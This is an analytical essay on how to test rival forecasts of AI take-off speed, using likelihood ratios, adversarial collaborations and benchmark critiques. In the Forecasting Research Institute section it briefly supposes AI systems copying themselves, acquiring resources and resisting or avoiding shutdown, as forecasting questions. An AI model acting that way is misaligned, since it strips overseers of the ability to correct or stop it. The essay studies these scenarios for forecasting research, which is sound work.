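In a joint essay in Asterisk in November 2025, members of the AI 2027 team and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system might beat human experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, then the newest models. They disagreed about what this would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think the benchmarks have poor construct validity: they do not measure the ability people take them to measure. One benchmark, SWE-Bench, tests whether AI can resolve reported problems in real software. Narayanan and Kapoor think a superhuman score on it would not show that AI could start replacing software engineers. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

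Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Thomas Larsen accept that there is a gap between benchmark scores and usefulness at work, but they think it is smaller than the other team does. They treat some benchmarks, such as RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, as important evidence of how close AI research is to automation. In effect, the two teams disagree about how much real work a given score implies. To settle that, someone would have to compare scores with what happened to the corresponding work, since more benchmark results wouldn't be enough.

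Surveys of AI use cause the same problem. The American Medical Association found that a majority of doctors were using AI, which sounds like rapid adoption in a risky field. In their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the figure includes doctors who use AI to transcribe dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 per cent in 2023 to about 12 per cent in 2024. They also observe that as more data on adoption comes out, each side seems to grow more certain of its own interpretation. This can happen without dishonesty, since someone who counts access to AI and someone who counts changes in how people work can both find support in the same survey.

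Better access to evidence does not necessarily resolve uncertainty. METR's researchers saw confidential evidence inside Anthropic, but their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of what Anthropic redacted had "multiple plausible interpretations". Researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain.

Forecasters sometimes agree because a definition is loose. Field and colleagues asked 25 participants about AI systems that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing the most advanced models. They also cite a stricter definition, which requires AI that could replace any remote research worker at the leading companies. They chose the broader one to avoid leading the participants, but it also made agreement easy, since a sceptic and an enthusiast can both expect AI to contribute. Seventeen participants described a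 similar path, in which AI helps with programming, then works more independently, and eventually makes scientific discoveries. Their predictions diverged about what would happen once AI systems became autonomous developers of AI.

The interviews also suggest why people draw opposite lessons from the same history. Most researchers at leading companies saw a clear path of incremental improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take conceptual breakthroughs to overcome. One former company researcher had watched objection after objection turn out to be false. Academics remembered decades of promises that the field had failed to keep, and the more sceptical participants added that companies have investors to impress. One professor, however, saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. Only 25 of the 182 people invited volunteered, and ten of the 25 were recruited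 through personal contacts and recommendations, so Field and colleagues can't tell us how common each opinion is, and their interviews are more useful for the reasons participants gave.

### Evidence that neither side has to accept

Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended CSET's workshop in July 2025. Carlini later brought the two teams together to write the joint essay. Participants spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term. According to the essay, they were all quite surprised when the effort failed. They disagreed wildly about the long run, but their predictions for the next few years largely overlapped.

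More troublingly, Toner and colleagues concluded from the workshop that new evidence may not resolve the argument in time. After a surprise, each camp can use its assumptions to explain why events will return to the course it expected.

They give an example for each side. AI models of the time were bad at using a computer with a mouse and keyboard, which people find easy. Someone who expects slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence. Someone who expects fast progress could attribute it to the software that connects the model to the computer, and predict that performance will catch up rapidly once developers improve that software. The second example seems to support the fast view. AI can do a growing share of research tasks, and each newly automated task should help to automate the next. A sceptic can reply that these tasks are unusually self-contained and easy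 to describe and assess. If so, rapid progress on them only means that AI will reach the next obstacle sooner.

Either reply is reasonable and could be correct, but without a deadline, a believer can repeat it every year. "The tools are bad" implies a quick recovery once the tools improve, so forecasters should drop it if good tools arrive and the failures continue. "The remaining tasks are different" implies that automation will stall at some point, so forecasters should drop it if AI goes on to do those tasks.

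Forecasters who expect a fast take-off have a scenario with specific dates, which makes their record easier to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in AI 2027, a figure they later raised to roughly 75 per cent. They calculated that at 65 per cent the take-off would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, rather than during 2027. That adjustment is sensible if the scenario has the right mechanism and the wrong dates. But a sceptic can also accept the 65 per cent figure, because progress before AI research is automated is weak evidence of whether an intelligence explosion will follow.

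The team has at least revised its forecasts in both directions. Between April and November 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI in the strict sense moved from 2028 to 2030, Larsen's from 2031 to 2033 and Lifland's from 2031 to 2035. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Kokotajlo's date for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. When METR published its estimate in November 2026, the team calculated that AI had sped up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Even the most aggressive version of the team's model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of so large a speed-up by then. The surprise favoured the fast view, but Lifland and colleagues treated it as a failure of the model and looked for the error.

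Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately offer fewer dates. They regard detailed scenarios for 2035 or 2045 as meaningful only within their opponents' worldview, because they think people and institutions could still bring about radically different futures. Their position is coherent, but it gives an outsider less to check. The most useful exception is in a footnote to their guide, where they concede that recursive self-improvement would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong.

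### The same predictions for different reasons

The joint essay is the best public record of what the two teams expected, and of how little some of their agreement meant.

| Shared prediction | Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Before AGI in the strict sense, AI is a normal technology | This is a phase, which ends around the time AI can do everything | This is how powerful technologies usually behave |
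| AI will soon beat experts on most existing benchmarks | Some of these scores show how near automated research is | The scores are a poor guide to what AI can do in a job |
| In 2029 AI might still bungle a simple flight booking | Developers will probably fix such errors within 10 years | Fixing them will probably take much longer |
| AGI in the strict sense will probably not arrive before 2029 | It is plausible by 2027, but their medians run from 2030 to 2035 | It needs a long exchange with the real world, which limits its pace |

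A government that read only the first column might conclude that the experts agree about the next few years, and it would be roughly right. But it would be wrong to wait and see whether their predictions come true. If AI still fails to book flights in 2029, one team will think a fix is a few years away, the other will think it is decades away, and the failure will be consistent with both views.

Both teams predicted that before AGI, automating part of AI research would leave a bottleneck elsewhere, so research would accelerate "but not dramatically so". They didn't give a number, so whether they were right depends on what counts as dramatic. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic is close to a doubling. Cotra explains that Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as roughly that, a doubling that AI plausibly caused. Both teams were wrong by that standard,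 but someone who expected "dramatically" to mean a tenfold acceleration would say they were right.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Both teams also predicted that in early 2029 "AIs will not be able to independently discover new science". The mathematical results of autumn 2026 cast serious doubt on that prediction.

In September OpenAI announced its solution to the Millennium Prize Problem on fluid flow. Guillen (2026) notes in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* that the solution came from an internal language model. In November Anthropic proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof of the conjecture VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own proof later that day.

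The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two similar-looking quantities that mathematicians compute from a square grid of numbers. A short sequence of additions and multiplications is enough to compute the determinant. Under the conjecture, the length of any such sequence for the permanent must grow faster than every polynomial in the size of the grid. Researchers had treated the conjecture since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that the two companies proved different lower bounds on the length needed for the permanent. The two results came on the same day, which makes them hard to dismiss as a fluke.

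Whether the shared prediction has failed depends on what "science" and "independently" mean, and neither team defined them. If "science" excludes mathematics, the prediction still stands. The meaning of "independently" is harder to settle. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that human researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues that mathematicians should decide what they want to happen to their subject instead of asking what will happen to it. That choice is part of research, and on a strict reading AI has not discovered anything independently until it makes the choice itself. But we credit a graduate student with a theorem even if a supervisor suggested the problem. The prediction has failed by that more ordinary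 standard, more than two years early, at least where people supplied only the question.

An observation that surprises both sides is still evidence for the side that gave it the higher probability. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland agreed to the 2029 prediction "only barely", since they considered AGI in 2027 plausible. Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect AGI any time soon. Neither team published a probability for scientific discovery, but if the first would have given it 30 per cent and the second 10 per cent, the results would be three times as likely on the first team's view, which is evidence for that view but far from decisive.

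Both teams expected no independent discoveries because they expected no AGI by early 2029 and assumed that the two would arrive together. Instead, AI settled some of the most famous problems in mathematics while it still could not do everything people do. The teams' shared assumption was wrong, which counts against both accounts. It also makes the proofs weaker evidence that AGI is near than either team would have thought in 2025.

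The proofs provide little evidence about the central claim of the slow view, that a new capability takes a long time to affect society. In July 2026, before any of these results, Narayanan told a machine-learning conference that no milestone in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work, and a proof about prime numbers is consistent with that. They are, however, some evidence against the further idea that advanced capabilities require slow interaction with the real world, because companies produced the proofs without waiting for society to adopt anything.

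### Was the reply ready beforehand?

A defender of the slow view could answer that mathematics is a special case. A computer can check each step of a proof written in a formal language, so a company can generate a huge number of attempts and learn from the ones that work. Nobody can check a marketing strategy or a new research programme that way. This reply would be much less convincing if its supporters had come up with it after seeing the results.

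The reply has the same form as the sceptical answer that Toner and colleagues had already published in January 2026, which was that AI was automating the tasks whose results are easiest to assess. Newman's slow scenario of January 2025 was more specific, because it included AI setting records on very hard mathematical problems. But those problems had known answers, and proving a new result is a different kind of work.

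The record is less favourable to the reply for research mathematics. In July 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt, in remarks reposted by Willison (2025), named long-term planning, consistency, scarce training data and "unclear rewards" as obstacles to high-quality autonomous AI research in the subject. He said that many of the same obstacles kept AI from doing other jobs. Litt allowed that some or all of them might soon be overcome, and he was not speaking for the slow view. But his list shows that, a year before the results, an expert did not regard research mathematics as an easy, checkable exception. Narayanan and Kapoor did not exempt it from the joint prediction either. The reply therefore deserves partial credit, since the general principle was on record in advance but its use to explain this result was not.

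Partial credit matters because people often change the test once AI passes it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have said it was time to panic if AI solved Millennium Problems. He now complains of a "neverending shell game", in which people respond to each achievement by insisting that nobody ever doubted it and naming another that would really impress them. The complaint is fair against anyone who names the next test only after AI passes the last one, but less fair against someone who explained beforehand why AI would master one kind of task first.

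Even a late reply can become useful if the person giving it accepts its implications. If AI succeeded at the proofs because they were easy to check, it should remain much weaker where checking is slow or a matter of judgement. Many people already place this gap between carrying out research and deciding what to research. Fifteen of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed made this distinction, and they often expected deciding what to research to be harder for AI. Two thought that having ideas was easy and that the real bottleneck was telling good ones from bad. *AI in mathematics 2026 from assistant to top researcher* (2026) reports that mathematicians were saying much the same in the summer of 2026, that AI could carry out research but not decide its direction.

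A good test would therefore be whether an AI system can choose its own mathematical questions that mathematicians, without knowing their source, find worth pursuing. Another would be whether one can make a discovery in a science where confirmation takes months of laboratory work. VentureBeat's list of November's results includes a candidate framework for a quantum theory of gravity. A proof checker can verify the mathematics in such a framework, but not whether gravity works that way.

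### Questions that expose the disagreement

A reader of the joint essay asked both teams what evidence in the next two or three years would change their minds most. Field and colleagues asked their participants a similar question, and 22 of the 25 transcripts contain some answer. Many answers were milestones, such as correct 10,000-line programs, medals in mathematics competitions, or an AI system that trains another model with almost no help. Some of these would impress people on both sides but wouldn't help decide between their views. Narrower questions work better, and each person should answer them in writing before seeing the others' answers.

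- How long will the next doubling take, and the one after that? Two people who both say "it doubles every four months" may give different answers here, and they can work out when their curves will be far enough apart for a measurement to tell between them.
- If AI got a perfect score on this test tomorrow, what would someone stop doing at work within a year? An answer of "nothing" shows that the person accepts the test but not what others take it to measure.
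- Would you still make this prediction if your reason for it turned out to be false? Had someone asked the two teams whether AI might make scientific discoveries without being generally capable, their shared assumption would have come out in 2025.
- What help may people give before the result stops counting as AI's own? The answer should say whether a person may choose the problem, suggest a strategy or pick the best of a thousand attempts.
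- Which people are you comparing AI with? Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, but they mean people with tools, possibly including AI. Their critic Scott Alexander answered with an argument about the limits of the human brain, so the two sides were not discussing the same contest.
- If the evidence goes against you, how long can your explanation last? Someone who blames poor software for AI's clumsiness with a mouse should say when better software ought to have cured it. Someone who expects a wall should name a task behind it, and a date by which AI still won't be able to do that task.
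- Suppose AI does 60 to 70 per cent of the tasks in AI research, but people still supply the important new ideas. What happens to the pace of progress over the next two years? The essay's reader put a version of this case to the AI 2027 team. It is a good one for both sides, because someone who expects the remaining tasks to fall quickly and someone who expects them to hold for decades cannot easily give the same answer.

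## Measuring how well an indicator separates the scenarios

Once two forecasters have written down what each expects to see, simple arithmetic gives the amount by which a result should change their minds. It is easiest in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. Someone who gives the fast scenario a 50 per cent chance has odds of 50 ÷ 50 = 1. At 80 per cent, the odds are 80 ÷ 20 = 4. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when evidence arrives, is then a single multiplication:

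odds after the result = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under the fast scenario divided by its probability under the slow one. If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1, and even an impressive result is no reason to change one's mind.

### A weak indicator and a strong one

Suppose an analyst gives the fast and slow scenarios a 50 per cent chance each and is considering two indicators for the next two years. The first is whether AI systems will saturate a certain benchmark, which the analyst thinks is 95 per cent likely in the fast scenario and 90 per cent likely in the slow one. The second is whether an AI system will complete a research project that takes a specialist a month, which the analyst thinks is 60 per cent likely in the fast scenario and 15 per cent likely in the slow one.

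| Result | If fast | If slow | Likelihood ratio | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI saturates the benchmark | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| AI does not saturate it | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 33% |
| AI passes the test | 60% | 15% | 4 | 80% |
| AI fails the test | 40% | 85% | 0.47 | 32% |

Saturating the benchmark would shift the analyst's probability by one percentage point. Saturating ten such benchmarks, all independent of one another, would bring it to only 63 per cent, well below where one pass on the harder test would put it.

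The benchmark would be informative if AI did not saturate it, but the analyst thinks there is only a 7.5 per cent chance of that. We can compare indicators before the results are in by averaging the possible changes in the analyst's estimate, weighting each by its probability. The average change is 2.5 percentage points for the benchmark and 22.5 for the test. This average is a simple measure of an indicator's value of information, meaning how much someone can expect the result to change their belief. For an analyst who starts at 50 per cent, it is always half the difference between the probabilities of a given result under the two scenarios, so they can rank a long list of indicators in a few minutes.

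### How one result can push people further apart

The analyst's probabilities are only one person's opinion. Suppose that Ana gives the fast scenario a probability of 70 per cent and accepts the analyst's estimates that AI has a 60 per cent chance of passing the test in the fast scenario and a 15 per cent chance in the slow one. Ben gives the fast scenario a probability of 10 per cent. He accepts the 60 per cent estimate but puts the chance of passing in the slow scenario at 50 per cent, because he thinks AI could master month-long projects without transforming research.

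AI passes the test. Ana's likelihood ratio is 4, so she moves from 70 to 90 per cent. Ben's is 60 ÷ 50 = 1.2, so he moves from 10 to 12 per cent. Both have updated correctly and in the same direction, but the gap between them has grown from 60 points to more than 78. Had AI failed, Ana would have dropped to 52 per cent and Ben to 8, a gap of 44 points. The expected gap before the test is about 60 points by Ana's probabilities and nearly 62 by Ben's, so neither can expect the test to narrow it.

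If Ben had accepted Ana's 15 per cent, one pass would have raised his estimate to 31 per cent, still well below Ana's. Four independent passes in a row would have raised his estimate to 97 per cent and hers to above 99. With his own figures, four passes raise his estimate to only 19 per cent.

Someone has to ask both sides for their likelihoods before the result is known, because afterwards Ben will be tempted to call the pass unsurprising, and Ana will be tempted to say that it could hardly have happened in a slow world. Each should give the probability of a pass in each scenario, including the one they don't believe in. A single overall forecast hides the disagreement. Ana thinks AI has a 47 per cent chance of passing and Ben thinks it has 51, so anyone who compared only those figures would conclude that they agreed about the test.

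The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people cannot disagree if they share the same prior beliefs and each knows the other's conclusion, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Ana and Ben have different priors, so his result does not rule out their disagreement. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical priors is problematic in practice.

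CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance, which ordinary probabilities can misrepresent. Its example is a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is between 1 in 6 and 4 in 6, and an honest estimate gives both bounds. An analyst can likewise give a range for a likelihood instead of a single number. If the chance of a pass is 60 per cent in the fast scenario and anywhere from 15 to 40 per cent in the slow one, the likelihood ratio is between 1.5 and 4. A pass then raises a 50 per cent probability of the fast scenario to between 60 and 80 per cent. If the range of ratios includes 1, the indicator may not be evidence for either scenario.

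### Counting the same evidence twice

If three tests call for much the same skill, an AI system that passes one will probably pass the others in either scenario, so the second and third passes add little evidence. Multiplying the tests' likelihood ratios would then overstate the evidence. For example, if each pass has a likelihood ratio of 4, the product is 64, which would raise an analyst's probability for the favoured scenario from 50 per cent to over 98 per cent.

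Analysts can account for overlap between indicators by estimating the probability of each result given the earlier ones. If a system that has passed the first test has a 95 per cent chance of passing the second in the fast scenario and 90 per cent in the slow one, the second pass has a likelihood ratio of 1.06. The two passes together have a ratio of 4.2, which raises the analyst's probability of the fast scenario to 81 per cent, compared with 94 per cent if the tests were treated as independent.

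Few people have tried to measure these overlaps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* acknowledges that its researchers did not know how strongly their questions were correlated, so they could not predict how participants would react to several surprises at once. Until someone measures the overlap, the safest course is to group indicators that share a cause and count each group as roughly one indicator.

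### Timing, access, cost and gaming

A high ratio is no use if the result arrives too late to act on. An indicator with a ratio of 3 that resolves next year may be more useful to a government than one with a ratio of 30 that resolves in the middle of the take-off.

Analysts also need to be able to see an indicator's result. Suppose only an AI company can run the month-long test, and it publishes half of its passes and none of its failures. A published pass is as informative as before, but silence could mean either a failure or an unpublished pass. Silence therefore lowers an analyst's probability from 50 per cent to 43 per cent, whereas a known failure would have lowered it to 32 per cent.

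Gaming does more damage because it also weakens the evidence from a pass. Suppose a system that would otherwise fail the test has a 40 per cent chance of passing because its developer trained it on similar projects. The chance of a pass rises from 60 to 76 per cent in the fast scenario and from 15 to 49 per cent in the slow one. The ratio between them falls from 4 to about 1.6, and a pass now raises the analyst's probability of the fast scenario to only 61 per cent. Developers can game some tests more easily than others, so an indicator with a lower ratio before gaming may be the better choice.

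Cost matters mainly for tests that must be repeated. An agency that can afford one expensive evaluation a year might learn more from a cheaper one every month, as long as the later results add new evidence.

### An experiment with people who disagreed

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out which questions would narrow disagreement about the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. That chance depends on much besides take-off speed, but the method would also work for disagreements about take-off speed.

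In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe how 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics worked together for eight weeks in the spring of 2023. The worried group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Participants from both groups read background material, argued on a forum and met in pairs on video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views.

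The participants summarised the opposing arguments well but hardly changed their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and raised their estimate from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The median worried participant spent 31 hours and lowered theirs from 25 to 20 per cent. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three cited how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI. Experience in other fields is a little more encouraging. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents on such projects. About 34 per cent reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent reported no shift, and 41 per cent gave an answer too complicated to classify.

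Participants and staff thought of about 250 questions that might change minds by 2030. For the most promising ones, each participant estimated the probability of a "yes" and the probability of a catastrophe after a "yes", and the researchers inferred the probability of a catastrophe after a "no". They then calculated each question's value of information on a logarithmic scale, so that a move from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent counted for more than a move from 15 to 18. They also calculated how much the answer would narrow the disagreement within each of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a worried participant.

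The best question for reducing disagreement was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the wild. In the median pair, the sceptic gave catastrophe a 0.2 per cent chance and the worried participant gave it 22.9, a gap of 22.7 points. The sceptic would stay at about 0.2 whatever the answer, while the worried participant would rise to about 30.5 after a "yes", widening the gap, and fall to about 19.4 after a "no". On average, the answer would narrow the gap by about one point, or 5 per cent.

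Two real participants had the same problem as Ana and Ben. Their answers imply that a "yes" has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 for the worried participant and 1.1 for the sceptic. Most of the expected agreement comes from a "no", which both thought more likely and which would reassure the worried participant.

Some of this is unavoidable, because a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't consistently expect more than a 10 per cent chance of ever raising that estimate above 1 per cent. Ten per cent of 1 per cent is already 0.1 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute also points out that if one question could be expected to settle most of a dispute, the two sides would already disagree less. Unlikely events can still change a forecast substantially. The median sceptic gave the METR question only a 1 per cent chance of a "yes", but would have raised their estimate of the risk tenfold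 after one.

Several popular indicators had no informational value for the median participant on either side, including whether the US economy would grow by at least 4 per cent a year from 2023 to 2030. A question about AI solving new mathematical problems did little better. The median worried participant's forecast would be 20 per cent after a "yes" and 24 per cent after a "no", and the median sceptic's would be 0.12 and 0.10 per cent. Breakthroughs like those of autumn 2026 would have done little to settle this disagreement.

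Of the questions resolving by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If well-known alignment researchers, who work on making AI do what people intend, halved their estimates of the risk, worried participants would change their own estimates a lot, while the median sceptic would not change theirs.

Two results bear more directly on take-off. The second-best question for bringing the two groups closer together was whether the computing power needed for the best performance in some major area of AI would fall a hundredfold within one month. Rosenberg and colleagues say both groups tended to treat that as a sign that AI could improve itself. Both groups also gave roughly a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100, but they disagreed about when AI would replace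 humans as the main force shaping the future. The median worried participant expected this by 2045 and the median sceptic by 2450.

One weakness of the study is that two participants may picture different events when they imagine a "yes". When asked how they would respond to an AI system resisting shutdown, a worried participant might imagine it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic might imagine a minor laboratory result that technically met the definition. Their likelihoods would then differ because they were judging different evidence. Asking each participant to describe briefly the "yes" they have in mind would reveal this.

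### Finding better questions through interviews

The institute's other approach was to ask experts for a chain of warning signs. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named an event, at least 10 per cent likely by a date such as 2030, that would substantially change this estimate, and gave the new estimate. Next, they repeated the step with a further event and a later date. Their answers form a conditional tree, a diagram in which each branch gives the chance of extinction if certain earlier events have happened. Because the later estimates take the earlier events as given, the method also helps prevent double counting.

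The researchers turned the interviews into 75 questions precise enough to settle. They checked each one for ways it could resolve "yes" if the event the expert had in mind didn't happen, or "no" if it did. Eight superforecasters then rated the questions. The team compared 13 of them with the ten most popular suitable AI questions on two forecasting websites, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites.

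The best of the 13 questions was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and draw an ineffective response. By the superforecasters' estimates, knowing the answer would remove about 6 per cent of their uncertainty about extinction, compared with 0.3 per cent for the best of the popular questions.

The comparison makes the interviews look somewhat better than they should, because people ask popular questions for many reasons and nobody had chosen these as clues to extinction. There were also only eight raters, all fairly sceptical about the risk. The method is expensive, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future. To use it for take-off speed, one would change the final question, perhaps to whether AI will go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to automating all of it in less than three years. The most informative questions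 would probably change as well, because a deadly accident involving AI is strong evidence of danger but weak evidence of acceleration.

### Three forecasters and six stages

In 2023 Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil spent three hours trying to find the source of their disagreement. Habryka, who hosted the conversation, gives their median forecasts in *AI Timelines* for when AI could do 99 per cent of the jobs that people did remotely at the time. Kokotajlo expected this in 4 years, Cotra in 13 and Erdil in 40. Kokotajlo then sketched a scenario in six stages, from early 2024 to late 2026, and all three estimated the chance of AGI by 2027 if events reached each stage.

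| Stage | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil | Reached by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 20% | 6% | |
| 1. A better model than GPT-4 that can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% | Yes |
| 2. A popular agent that works unattended | 65% | 37% | 12% | Yes, but late |
| 3. A bigger model that plays some new games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% | Too vague to grade |
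| 4. An agent that keeps learning from its customers' tasks and doubles AI researchers' productivity | 90% | 75% | 30% | Partly |
| 5. AI does almost all the research at its company | 95% | 87% | 95% | No |
| 6. Superintelligence | 100% | 100% | 100% | No |

Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil largely agreed about how strong the evidence from the first four stages would be, and differed mainly in their starting odds. Between the starting point and stage 4, Kokotajlo's odds rise from 1 to 9, a factor of 9, while Cotra's rise by a factor of 12 and Erdil's by about 7. In percentage points, however, the gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil grows from 44 to 60 over the same stages.

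Kokotajlo and Erdil stopped agreeing at stage 5, which multiplies Kokotajlo's odds by about 2 and Erdil's by 44. Erdil said that an AI system able to do basically all the work of running an AI company would almost certainly be AGI already. If it could only do the research, Erdil might update slightly or not at all. Erdil's likelihood ratio could therefore be 44 or close to 1, depending on how one sentence of the scenario is read.

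Stage 4 is the hardest to grade. METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate suggests that AI has had roughly the effect on research that Kokotajlo described, or a larger one, about a year later than in the scenario. But as of January 2026, AI systems still could not build up skills on the job. The percentages for stage 4 also can't be applied directly, because the forecasters imagined it arriving in the third quarter of 2025, with more time left before the deadline. Kokotajlo later explained that the scenario was a thought experiment and somewhat faster than the forecast behind it.

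The participants' comments from around the start of 2025 are just as useful as the table. Cotra had forecast that in about 2026 AI would saturate benchmarks of tasks lasting up to a few hours, but found that AI was improving on them almost twice as fast as expected. Cotra had also expected an AI assistant good enough to book flights and do simple shopping, but none had arrived. The fast benchmark progress shortened Cotra's timelines, and the lack of such an assistant lengthened them a little.

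Kokotajlo was much less troubled by the missing assistant, and Cotra identified the reason. They disagreed about a likelihood, namely how strongly someone who believed in superintelligence by 2027 should have expected such an assistant in 2024. Many people would say that person should have expected one, Kokotajlo hardly thought so, and Cotra was in between. Kokotajlo could point to a 2021 forecast in which useful assistants appear only at the start of 2026, so he had not invented an excuse afterwards.

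Erdil's forecasts included two milestones that are easier to check. Erdil predicted that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in perhaps five years, and it took less than two. Erdil also predicted that individual AI companies might earn about $30 billion a year after ten years, but a commenter calculated that OpenAI was on course to do so in about three. Erdil then shortened the forecast for remote work from 40 years to 30. The change was modest because Erdil considered AI's difficulty staying coherent over long tasks the more important obstacle, and progress on that had been only about as fast as Erdil expected.

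Suppose an AI system trained on some kinds of video game could play a kind it had never seen decently after an hour's practice. Seeing this in 2025 would have moved Erdil's timelines a long way towards Cotra's, and Cotra's close to Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo did not think the fast scenario needed this ability, so a failure would have changed his forecast little. The test is therefore worth running to find out whether Erdil's scepticism is wrong, but it is a poor test of Kokotajlo's view.

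### The Olympiad forecasts

An earlier and more famous disagreement was about the same gold medal. In September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, debated take-off at length (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky thought the world economy might grow at its usual rate until an AI system crossed some threshold of general ability and suddenly overwhelmed everything. Christiano expected what Cotra calls a slow take-off, in which every powerful system has slightly weaker predecessors that are already useful and profitable.

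Christiano and Yudkowsky had great difficulty finding anything to bet on. Economic growth of 10 per cent a year would have favoured Christiano, but he pointed out that Yudkowsky could not win that bet until the world ended. Christiano expected the revenue of Codex, OpenAI's programming model, to roughly double every year. Yudkowsky would not have been surprised if Codex had stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. Christiano objected that someone who makes no prediction in advance cannot claim later that events proved them right. The objection is sound, because a theory that allows almost any outcome must assign a low probability to each, so whichever one occurs is only weak evidence for the theory.

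Christiano later put the chance that AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the 2025 contest at less than 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 16 per cent. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. The likelihood ratio is at least 16 ÷ 8 = 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. Someone who had thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right should have moved to at least 67 per cent for Yudkowsky, and someone who had started at 10 per cent should have moved to at least 18 per cent.

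That is a small update, and most of it concerns how soon AI would become good at mathematics. Nearly everyone expected that to take longer than it did. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected the first gold in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, according to Rosenberg and colleagues.

The medal also did little to test whether progress comes in jumps, which was what the two disagreed about. Google DeepMind's systems had scored one point short of gold in 2024, so the final step was short, much as Christiano's general view would suggest. Consciousness researchers face the same difficulty when they test rival theories together. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* warns that seeking experiments on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to tests of peripheral matters. Yudkowsky and Christiano could have tested their disagreement more directly by forecasting the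 largest one-year improvement in AI's Olympiad score.

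## Choosing tests of what AI systems can do

The fast and slow scenarios for automated research differ only in the stage where experiments are chosen and the stages after it. Most tests of AI measure coding and other skills used in earlier stages, because those skills are the easiest to score. Anyone choosing a test therefore has to consider which stages of research it covers, as well as how reliable it is.

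### CSET's ladder of research skills

Toner and colleagues arrange the skills that AI research requires on a ladder, roughly from the easiest to automate to the hardest.

| Rung | Typical work | Benchmarks in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software and hardware engineering | Writing and fixing code, managing computing clusters, designing chips | Several |
| Conducting experiments | Setting up experiments, gathering and analysing data | A few |
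| Ideation | Proposing experiments, working out what the results mean | None known |
| Strategy and leadership | Setting a direction and priorities, running a whole research campaign | None known |

The upper two rungs matter most because AI cannot fully automate research without them. They are also the hardest to test. A realistic test of ideation would need a research group's code, datasets and records of past experiments. Companies keep these secret, and if test-makers use public ones, the answers may have been in the model's training data. Someone also has to judge whether the ideas are good. Toner and colleagues warn that we may see little evidence about the upper rungs until shortly before full automation. As a partial remedy, they suggest recording how long AI takes to get from each rung to the next. A sceptic can reasonably reject that method, because past speed is a poor guide if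 the upper rungs need a different kind of ability.

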